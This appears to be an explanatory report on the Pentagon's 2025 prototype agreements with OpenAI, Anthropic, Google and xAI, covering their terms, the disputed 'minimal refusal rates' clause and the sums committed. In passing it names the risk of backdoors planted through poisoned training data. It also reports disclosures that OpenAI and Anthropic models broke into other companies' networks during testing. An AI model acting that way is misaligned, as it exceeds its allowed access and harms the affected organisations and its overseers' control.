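# The Pentagon's 2025 Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

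## How the four awards came about, 2023 to July 2025

In June and July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with four artificial intelligence developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which runs the chatbot Grok. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. The companies were to help the military find uses for their most advanced models and build working prototypes, for both warfighting and office work. Early in 2026 a dispute over what the military may do with the models set Anthropic apart from the other three and drew public attention to the agreements, which had received little notice until then.

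The awards came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The department formed the office from several older bodies in June 2022, as the law firm Wiley noted in *DOD Devotes Resources to Responsible Adoption of Generative AI* (2023). When it announced the awards, the CDAO (2025) described its mission as speeding up the use of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield."

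Frontier AI companies, here the four just named, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A prototype agreement (in full, a prototype other transaction agreement) is a negotiated contract for developing a prototype, exempt from most standard federal purchasing rules. Its ceiling is the most the government may pay under it. An obligation is money the government has legally committed, which can be far less than the ceiling.

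In an agentic workflow, an AI system plans and carries out several steps using software tools, instead of only answering questions. Jonathan Elliott, a CDAO official, gave an example in remarks MeriTalk reported in June 2025. He could ask a model in a single prompt which components are on his computer's motherboard, and it would identify the board, search the internet, retrieve the documents, extract the data and put a summary in a spreadsheet. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) explains that a chatbot can draw up a holiday itinerary, while an agent can also book the hotel with your credit card.

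### From a task force to pilots

On 10 August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Task Force Lima in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Generative AI systems produce text, images or code on request, and include the large language models behind chatbots. Hicks put the CDAO in charge and told the task force to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor these tools across the department. That November she said that most available products were not "technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles," as quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

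The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) recommends both caution and buying commercial products, which are somewhat in tension. The task force warned that the models hallucinate (they produce false statements fluently), that nobody can fully explain their outputs, that they have security weaknesses, and that the techniques for testing them are limited. Leaders should therefore use them only where they fit the job, and test teams should work inside the pilot projects. But the department lacked the technical staff and computing power for large-scale use, and private developers were already working on the known faults. The task force therefore recommended relying on "commercial solutions and talent" and keeping the department's own research for military tasks that commercial products could not handle. It also complained that purchasing procedures built around hardware were causing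 delays.

In December 2024 the CDAO closed the task force and opened the Artificial Intelligence Rapid Capabilities Cell to act on the task force's findings with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, said the task force had made enough progress to move on to "actual execution," according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* (2024). The cell would try out promising tools, decide whether they helped and could scale, and then buy them for wide use. Plumb also argued that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting AI faster and that the lasting American advantage lay in commercial innovation, according to Clark's *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*, written for the department's news service.

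The cell inherited 15 uses that Task Force Lima had identified. The warfighting uses included command and control, operational planning, intelligence, cyber operations, uncrewed systems, and weapons development and testing. The office uses included personnel, finance, health records, legal analysis and procurement. Four "frontier AI pilots," two on each side, were to start immediately and run in 90-day increments. Together they were to cost about $35 million, less than a fifth of the ceiling on any one of the 2025 awards.

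### The companies loosen their rules

OpenAI also loosened its rules on military use in January 2024. Until 10 January, its usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare," which on a plain reading would have ruled out any deal with the Pentagon. The Intercept found that the revised policies still forbade using the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons, but no longer banned military use in general. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission," such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new wording put legality ahead of safety, since much of what an army does, including weapons development, is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower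 ban left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it was not involved with the weapons themselves.

Anthropic instead kept its published usage policy and negotiated contractual exceptions customer by customer. In mid-2024, it described exceptions for selected government agencies in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. These allowed legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns, but left the company's limits on weapons in place.

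In 2018, after employees protested against its part in a Pentagon project on using AI to identify targets, Google left the project and promised not to build AI for weapons designed to hurt people or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025, it removed both promises from its principles, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should build AI that "supports national security." The old promises would not have barred Google from every Pentagon contract, since they covered only weapons and surveillance, but they would have been much harder to reconcile with an open-ended contract that could include warfighting.

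### The awards of June and July 2025

OpenAI received the first award. On 16 June 2025, the department's daily list of contracts included a $200 million prototype agreement with the company for work "in both warfighting and enterprise domains," with completion expected in July 2026. The same day, OpenAI (2025) described the work in much milder terms. It wrote of transforming "administrative operations": health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchases, and "proactive cyber defense." It also said that all uses would have to comply with its policies.

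The Pentagon's and OpenAI's descriptions of the work diverged further a day later. A CDAO official told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*) that OpenAI would prototype agentic workflows, which the department needed to "increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies." An OpenAI spokesperson told the same outlet that the company's policies forbid using its services to develop or use weapons. Both statements can be true, because software that speeds up planning or logistics may make a force more lethal without being a weapon. But they did not specify which military uses would fall under the ban, and the spokesperson acknowledged that the applications were "yet to be determined."

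The CDAO announced the other three awards on 14 July. It said the four companies would help it "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas," but did not name the areas or any products. When Task & Purpose asked whether the contracts covered control of live weapons or classified information, a defense official repeated the wording of the press release.

The CDAO did make clear that it wanted people as well as software. In the same announcement, it said headquarters staff and the combatant commands could already use general-purpose models through an Army service, and other units had them inside existing data platforms, so the new money was not mainly for chatbot access. The awards would bring in "the best U.S.-based frontier AI talent" to work on the department's own problems, while the companies learned what the military needed. The CDAO called this approach "commercial-first."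 Doug Matty, who had by then succeeded Plumb, justified this by saying that integrating products already on the market would get advanced AI into warfighting, intelligence and business systems sooner. The approach matched Task Force Lima's advice to buy, but the awards had much higher ceilings.

The companies' announcements differ in how much they commit to.

- Anthropic was the most specific about the work. Under a two-year agreement it would look with the department for the most useful applications, build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data" (that is, further trained on it), and help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Claude was already running on classified networks through the software company Palantir.
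- Google mostly offered infrastructure. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, listed the company's specialized AI chips, its Agentspace product for building agents, and its data centers across the continental United States. He wrote only that the department "may" deploy them.
- xAI (2025) used the occasion to launch a government division. It advertised Grok 4, its newest model, along with custom models for national security and engineers with security clearances. Versions for classified networks were to follow "soon."

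### Questions about testing

Within weeks, critics were asking what the department had checked before it signed. DefenseScoop put the question to the CDAO for its article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. A defense official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" of the models during prototyping. The official added that it was applying "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle," but declined to say more.

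This is a defensible plan for the future, since a prototype phase is a sensible place to test and Task Force Lima had wanted test teams inside the pilots. But it does not answer the question about the past. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the CDAO's main predecessor, thought the office had missed an easy chance to say that it would work with each company on testing and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. He did not object to experiments, but he worried about operational use, where people might use the models for intelligence analysis or war plans and a confident error could have serious consequences.

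Khlaaf, by now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, went further. Proper evaluation usually takes much longer than these four awards took to arrange, she said, and the department had recently halved its operational test office. Based on published results, she thought the models would probably miss the usual thresholds for critical military systems. She also argued that even experiments carry risks. If engineers fine-tune a model on sensitive military data, outsiders may be able to extract that data from the model's outputs. Someone could also plant a hidden fault in the web data used to train commercial models and trigger it later. She worried about routine office uses too, because small errors in paperwork can affect important decisions.

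Outsiders cannot easily assess her claim about the four models' fitness, because it rests on public test results and the department released none of its own. The point about fine-tuning is more concrete, because Anthropic had said it would fine-tune using department data.

Anthropic was the only one of the four companies to reply to DefenseScoop. It cited "rigorous safety testing," an international certification for managing AI, and public rankings in which Claude did well at resisting manipulation and avoiding falsehoods. It added that it does not share its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Shanahan had said that access to the weights would let the government do far more than access to the model alone. Good scores on public rankings are some evidence of general reliability, but little evidence of how well a model will do a particular military task. The matter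 was still open the following spring, when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether the department had put Grok through any test and evaluation process (Warren 2026).

### The choice of xAI

Khlaaf's most vivid example was Grok. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that the chatbot had improved significantly. Four days later it was calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, praising Adolf Hitler and targeting people with antisemitic tropes. xAI apologized, as AFP reported in *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025), and received its award on 14 July. Khlaaf traced the episode to a change xAI had made to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. She concluded that if a few lines from the vendor can change a model's output that much, the vendor has too much influence over any military system built on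 it.

On 18 July, ten Jewish House Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the xAI contract (Office of Representative Laura Friedman, *Rep. Friedman Leads Jewish House Members Demanding Answers on $200M Pentagon Contract*, 2025). They also raised Musk's possible influence over the program (Jewish Insider, *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*, 2025). A bipartisan group led by Senators Jacky Rosen and James Lankford wrote to Musk, asking what xAI does to prevent antisemitic output from Grok (Axios, *Scoop: Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language*, 2025).

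Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about the contract itself on 10 September. Her letter, summarized in her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), relied heavily on a former Pentagon contracting official, who had said that the xAI deal "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. For part of 2025, Musk had led the cost-cutting effort known as DOGE as a special government employee, with access to contracting data. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him during that time, whether DOGE had reviewed it, what xAI was to do, how the department would use Grok, and who would be accountable for any failures. She also saw no sign of limits on how Musk could use the data xAI gathered.

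The timing and the former official's account give some support to the suspicion of favoritism, but no public evidence shows that Musk intervened. Relations between Musk and the White House were also poor just before the award. Mathews (2025) recalled in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that President Trump had threatened in June to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies.

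The department never publicly explained why it chose xAI. In July its representative told Mathews that it was "excited to work" with the companies. When DefenseScoop asked about Warren's letter, a spokesperson said only that the department replies to members of Congress directly (*Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*). Warren has not reported a reply from Hegseth. Her office's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026) cites the letter but mentions no answer. In July 2026, writing about a later set of AI contracts, Warren (2026) complained of the department's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers."

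## What the agreements require and how they were changed

The Pentagon answered few questions about the four awards, but the law it made them under fixes some of their terms. The Intercept reported many of the other terms in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* in September 2026, after a lawsuit over the contracts.

### Outside the standard purchasing rules

Prototype agreements are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets standard clauses on accounting, audits, disputes and other matters for most federal purchases. Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, authorizes them. According to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, officials and companies start these negotiations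 with a "blank sheet of paper." The aim is to attract companies that avoid government work because of its special accounting systems, slow awards and demands for intellectual property. GAO warned that this freedom can also reduce transparency and weaken oversight of contractors' spending.

Some of the missing clauses are important for AI. A standard defense contract obliges the company to keep working during a dispute, as Trope explained in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, but a prototype agreement does so only if the parties write that duty in. They must also negotiate the department's rights to modify and upgrade what it pays for. Trope considers these rights essential in military AI because systems need new training data and must meet new threats. If a company keeps its model weights to itself, as Anthropic said it does, the department depends on that company for updates.

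The department may use a prototype agreement only if at least one of four conditions holds:

- A nontraditional defense contractor (roughly, a company that does not usually work for the Pentagon) or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
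- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

OpenAI's agreement appears to qualify under the first condition. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a contracts database entry under the agreement's official number, lists significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. Even very large companies can count as nontraditional, and GAO puts Microsoft and the drugmaker AstraZeneca in that category. The legal definition of a prototype includes business processes and pilots of commercial technology for defense purposes, so adapting an existing language model for logistics staff can qualify.

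The size of an agreement determines who has to approve it. If the department expects a prototype project to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that the project qualifies and that this type of agreement is essential to its success. Above $500 million, a more senior official makes the decision, and the department must notify Congress's defense committees 30 days in advance. The thresholds apply to each transaction separately, so the four awards, with ceilings of $200 million each, did not require advance notice even though the ceilings total $800 million.

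An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must still normally let the head of GAO examine the company's records until three years after the final payment. Exceptions include one for companies that had no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year. The department can also waive the requirement if it tells Congress and GAO why.

The Pentagon's notice described OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount" agreement. In such agreements, the two sides normally set a price in advance for each milestone, such as a report, a demonstration or a working prototype. The government pays that price when the company reaches the milestone, regardless of what the work cost. The roughly $2 million committed to OpenAI at signing therefore covers only what the department has ordered so far.

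### Production without a second competition

A successful prototype can lead directly to a much larger purchase. Under the U.S. Code, the department may give the same company a follow-on production contract without competition if it chose the company competitively for the prototype and the company completed the prototype successfully. The department decides whether a prototype has succeeded. For software, "production" can mean continued or wider use. If the department expects the follow-on to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify the defense committees at the time.

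Production agreements can be very large. GAO reported that the Army gave Microsoft one worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years for augmented-reality headsets. Hardware and software problems then delayed the program, and the Army cut it back and planned a new competition.

It therefore matters whether the department held a competition for the 2025 awards. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as "competed," through a program solicitation under full and open competition. But it links the award to no published call for proposals and gives the number of bidders as "not applicable," so the label is little help in judging how many rivals OpenAI faced. The entry is also not fully reliable, since it places the work in Las Vegas, while the Pentagon's own notice places most of it in the Washington area.

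xAI's case is harder to judge. The account of the former contracting official whom Warren cited suggests that there was some selection process, but not that xAI went through it on the same terms as the other companies. If xAI did not, the department would have a weaker legal basis for awarding it production work without a competition.

The department does not know how often prototypes reach production. GAO found that it obligated more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024 and reported $2 billion in production agreements. It had no systematic count of the standard contracts that grew out of prototypes. It also lacked full data on how much nontraditional contractors took part, although attracting them is one of the main arguments for using prototype agreements. GAO concluded that the department could not assess how far these agreements were delivering useful equipment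 to the forces.

Ten of the 18 weapon programs that GAO examined planned to switch from prototype agreements to standard contracts for production. Officials said this would give them a better view of contractors' costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. The sample was small, GAO did not choose it to be representative, and it consisted of missile defense, artillery and space programs, which have little in common with a language model. Still, the worry about costs probably applies at least as much to AI, because the department has few comparable purchases to check a price against.

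The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, including one to track standard production contracts that follow from prototypes. Its use of these agreements, counting both prototypes and production, had grown from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025, three months before OpenAI's award, Hegseth made them the default for programs on the department's software acquisition track.

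Individual agreements are also hard for outsiders to follow. USAspending, the government's main public spending site, omits them. In February 2026, the government began redirecting visitors from the older procurement database to a site that requires an account, as Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Neither database would have shown the full text of the four agreements anyway.

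### What the companies agreed to do

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the original agreements with all four companies and later amendments.

The agreements mainly require the companies to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The intended uses range from logistics and intelligence to warfighting and automated decision-making, and the work includes finding specific applications. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*, a trade-press report from July 2025, describes agents that would read classified data, reason about it and make recommendations inside the department's existing systems. These include the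 Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs and the military uses for targeting.

All four agreements also contain a provision for two-way information sharing. The companies provide their best language models, brief officials on how the models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the department's strategies for adopting AI. In return, the department may give them test datasets for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI." Some of the briefings take place in classified settings.

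This exchange is useful because engineers who do not know what a planning staff does are unlikely to build a good tool for it. But it also puts the companies in an unusual position, because they advise the department on how to adopt frontier AI, may see its plans, and could later receive production contracts without competing for them. Involving four rivals should stop any one of them from steering the strategy toward its own product, but it is less likely to produce advice that the department should buy less AI.

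Engineers and policy experts from the companies also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated situation. The Pentagon hoped this contact would help refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems."

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that the documents appear to be the first to spell out the extent of this collaboration. She described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published passages are stronger evidence of close collaboration than of work on those particular systems. They mention warfighting and autonomous systems, but the autonomous systems could be weapons or something else, such as supply vehicles. The redactions make it impossible to tell how much of the work concerned targeting.

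The last main task is "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which the companies predict what dangers their upcoming models might pose. In the contracts, the department says frontier labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of developments. It wants their forecasts so that it can "avoid strategic surprise."

Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that asking companies to report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. She said the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing,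 and questioned whether such companies are fit to help design safeguards.

Her argument about the conflict of interest seems right, and the contract language does little to address it. A vendor has an obvious reason to play down a fault that might lose it a sale. The break-ins are more ambiguous evidence. They show that the companies failed to control their own tests, but the public knows about them partly because the companies disclosed them. The companies also know things about unreleased models that outside assessors can't learn without their help. It would be sensible for the department to treat the companies' forecasts as one input and have someone else test the models. The risk is that the department, with its operational test office cut back, will rely on the forecasts because they are what is available.

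### OpenAI's extension and the "minimal refusal rates" text

OpenAI's agreement began on 16 June 2025 and was due to end on 15 June 2026, but an amendment later moved the end to 15 June 2027, according to HigherGov. These dates largely explain why other sources differ on its length. The Pentagon's June 2025 notice estimated completion in July 2026, a few weeks after the original end date. Maginative reported a two-year window for each of the four agreements, which matches OpenAI's extended term. Officials may have planned on two years from the start, which would explain Maginative's early report.

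Later versions of the agreements also added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. One description it left readable has caused the most trouble.

A version of OpenAI's third modification, P00003, includes among its deliverables the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. The document defines Mission Models as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates," according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026, according to a separate form that it and the government both signed that day.

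Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, usually for safety reasons. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for instance, declines to help rank enemy fighters as targets for drone strikes. A military customer has legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals, because its staff routinely work on weapons and violence. But the phrase could describe a model that answers ordinary staff questions about munitions, or one that will help with nearly anything. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards." Its meaning remains unclear because the released text gives no examples of requests the model should accept and does not describe the national security problems.

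OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the final contract. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the released document appeared to be an early draft from the department. He said OpenAI had rejected the language and the department had agreed to remove it.

The government changed its account of the document several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. When asked by the reporters, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate.

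Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he was not sure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation and later stopped replying. Some days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no definite date. No corrected version appears to have become public by early December 2026.

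OpenAI itself says the department proposed the language, so there is little doubt that at some point the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse. It is unclear whether OpenAI accepted that wording on 6 February. OpenAI says it "has never agreed" to it, and the final document could easily disprove that, which is some reason to believe the denial. The Pentagon's denial is narrower. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which could be true even if an earlier, superseded version had contained it. Releasing the signed P00003 would settle the question, but neither party has done so.

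### The modification of 27 February 2026

Three weeks after P00003 was signed, OpenAI signed P00004, which allows the military to use its models on classified networks. Anthropic had refused to sign a comparable deal without contractual limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. P00004 still covers Mission Models, under the same heading as the disputed document, but the government redacted all the text beneath that heading, so the public cannot see how the parties defined them.

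P00004 also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government staff to install and use the system. The Intercept reported that the engineers may go to "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations in a region or field) and theater components. This clause could bring the talent that the CDAO wanted much closer to military operations. It may also help with safety, since an engineer on site can notice when people use a model for something it does badly. But the engineer works for the vendor, and the readable text does not establish whether an engineer could stop such a use.

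OpenAI says the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders cannot check who monitors the system or what happens if someone breaks a rule. Those details may be in a section titled "System Oversight," which the government redacted in full.

OpenAI's tools for unclassified work went through a separate approval process. The Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved list on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

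The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but they are not enough to tell whether those companies accepted looser terms. OpenAI's is the only classified-network agreement in the release, and The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent documents for the other contractors.

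## How much money was committed, and how it compares with Pentagon AI spending

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives OpenAI's agreement a value of $200 million, with $1,999,998 obligated at the time of award. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same two figures for each of Anthropic, Google and xAI, whose agreements were awarded that day. Together the four agreements had ceilings of $800 million and obligations of $7,999,992, or 1% of the ceilings. All the obligated money came from the fiscal 2025 budget for research, development, test and evaluation.

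Press coverage often treated the larger number as money the Pentagon would spend. Task & Purpose wrote that the Pentagon was "going to spend almost $1 billion." Breaking Defense was more careful, explaining that the total would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised all its options on all four contracts. The official lists probably encouraged the misreading by using "value" where the CDAO's press release used "ceiling."

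### xAI's award under another name

The July list has awards to Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, but it does not mention xAI. The same day, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

AIQ Phase does business as xAI, so a search of contract records for "xAI" or "Grok" can easily miss the agreement. The June 2025 version of xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, a standard contract for federal customers, identifies the seller as "AIQ Phase LLC dba [doing business as] xAI." *AIQ Phase*, the company's profile in the HigherGov contracts database, dates its founding to May 2024 and its registration as a federal contractor to July 2025, the month of the award.

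### Obligations since the awards

The public entries for the four agreements are HigherGov's records for OpenAI, Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*).

| Company | Name in the records | Obligated at award | Latest recorded total | Entry last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | $1,999,998 | $1,999,999 | 31 March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
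| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |

OpenAI's recorded total rose by one dollar in nine months. The entry was last updated after both February 2026 modifications, including the one that allowed OpenAI's models on classified networks, so neither seems to have brought OpenAI significant new money through this agreement. The dollar may be a nominal sum that accompanied a change of terms, but the entry doesn't include a reason.

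Nobody has updated the entries for the other three companies since August 2025, so they do not show whether the department has ordered more work since then. They do show that, within a month of signing, these agreements had two-year terms ending on 14 July 2027.

Each of the four entries also lists the agreement's maximum value as about $2 million and describes the agreement as fully funded. The $200 million figure appears only in the Pentagon's announcement, which the database reproduces. This suggests the department had not yet priced any further work when it filed the entries. It can order up to about $198 million more in work from each company later.

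In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training," fully funded from the start, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is 75% more than the amount obligated under OpenAI's better-known CDAO agreement, and together the two come to about $5.5 million. Poulson, who drew attention to the Cyber Command agreement in the spring of 2026, called it OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government.

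These figures are a minimum, because public records have large gaps. Spending on classified work may never appear in them. When military units use a model through another company's software, as some use Claude through Palantir, they pay that company. The department sends Congress an annual list of its prototype and production agreements but does not publish it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. The department's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department itself did not know how many such agreements it had or what they were worth.

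The department also did not release prices for the classified-network agreements it announced in May 2026, and in July Warren was still asking for their full terms.

### Is 1% unusually low?

Defense contracts often have ceilings far above the amount obligated. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Department of Defense also announced a contract worth up to $2.18 billion for new avionics in training aircraft, and obligated $8.8 million, or 0.4%. A month later, it announced the other three AI awards alongside a $464 million contract for running an air base, for which it initially obligated $15,000. Under contracts like these, the department commits most of the money through individual orders over many years.

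OpenAI's agreement now runs for two years, and by the last public count the department had obligated 1% of its ceiling. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) had argued that the award differed from many of the Pentagon's big technology contracts, which spread a large headline figure over as much as a decade and guarantee only a small part of it, because OpenAI's was due to finish in about a year. That was a reasonable reading of the notice in June 2025, but it has not held up well.

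The four agreements started with $8 million, or 1% of their potential value, which looks low for AI contracts. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, found that the government had obligated $7.2 billion on AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion, or about 8%. At that rate, the four agreements would have started with roughly $64 million.

The obligations look quite ordinary, however, next to other agreements of the same legal type. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts about 7,400 of these agreements in 2024, worth $18 billion, an average of around $2.4 million each. The Pentagon committed slightly less than that to each frontier AI company, but the $200 million ceiling made the awards stand out.

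### Why there is no single AI budget

There is no good figure for the four companies' share of the Pentagon's AI budget, because the department does not buy AI from one account. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains part of the reason. The Pentagon created a dedicated appropriation for software in recent years, but it is still a limited pilot. Military commands mostly buy AI software with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training and repairs. The CDAO's four awards used research money. If a prototype succeeds and a command starts paying for it, the spending may therefore move from one account to another without being labeled "AI" in either.

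Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he was arguing for more money for such software. He disclosed this interest, which is more reason to doubt his recommendation than his description of the accounts. He also described an $87.6 billion emergency request that the White House sent to Congress in June 2026, including $67.1 billion for defense. Its closest item to AI was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy," with no breakdown.

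The word "autonomy" is the main source of confusion in comparisons with Pentagon AI spending. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department requested $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" for fiscal 2027. Much of that money would buy aircraft, boats and supplies, though people often have such figures in mind when they talk about military AI spending. A drone may contain little AI, and it has little in common with a language model that drafts plans for a headquarters.

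Most of the drone money was to go through one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the group's 2027 request at $54.6 billion, up from a 2026 budget of $225.9 million. The ceilings of the four AI agreements, spread over two years, come to $400 million a year, which is nearly twice the group's 2026 budget but 0.7% of its 2027 request.

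Congress may also never approve the 2027 request. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the department was counting on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority, for most of the group's money. The department wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion total to come through reconciliation, but by July senior Republican appropriators had publicly doubted that another such bill would pass, according to Lackey.

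Counting contracts instead of budget lines avoids some of these problems. In the data used by Dawson and colleagues, federal AI obligations rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The Defense Department held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and $90.7 billion, or 98.9%, of their potential value. The four agreements' combined ceilings equal about 0.9% of the department's potential AI spending, and their obligations equal about 0.1% of the whole government's.

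Those shares are rough. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* analyzes federal contracts, and its summary sorts them by industry code. The HigherGov entries for the four agreements have no industry code, so the study may not count them. The summary's growth figures are also inconsistent. It reports that the potential value of the department's contracts grew by 1,605% from 2024, which implies a starting point of about $5.3 billion, but it gives only $4.6 billion for the entire government that year. Spending probably did grow very fast, with defense dominating the growth, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

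The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, used a broader definition. It found that the department had allocated at least $75 billion to "AI-driven programs" since 2016, an average of about $7.5 billion a year, and thought the true total could be far larger. If the companies received their full ceilings, they would get $400 million a year, about 5% of that average. The amount the department obligated at signing was about 0.1% of the average.

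The least disputed comparison is with the whole defense budget, which was roughly $1 trillion in 2025. The four ceilings would equal 0.04% of that each year, and the recorded obligations are less than 0.001%.

### Small sums for the companies

The money was also small for the companies. When OpenAI won its award, it reported annual recurring revenue of $10 billion, and Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million was 2% of that. Spread over two years, the award would equal 1% of that revenue each year. OpenAI had also raised $40 billion from investors that March, 200 times the award's ceiling.

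Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March 2026, according to an investor whom the Financial Times cited and Poulson quoted. At the March rate, the company takes in about $2 million an hour, roughly the amount the Pentagon obligated to it in July 2025.

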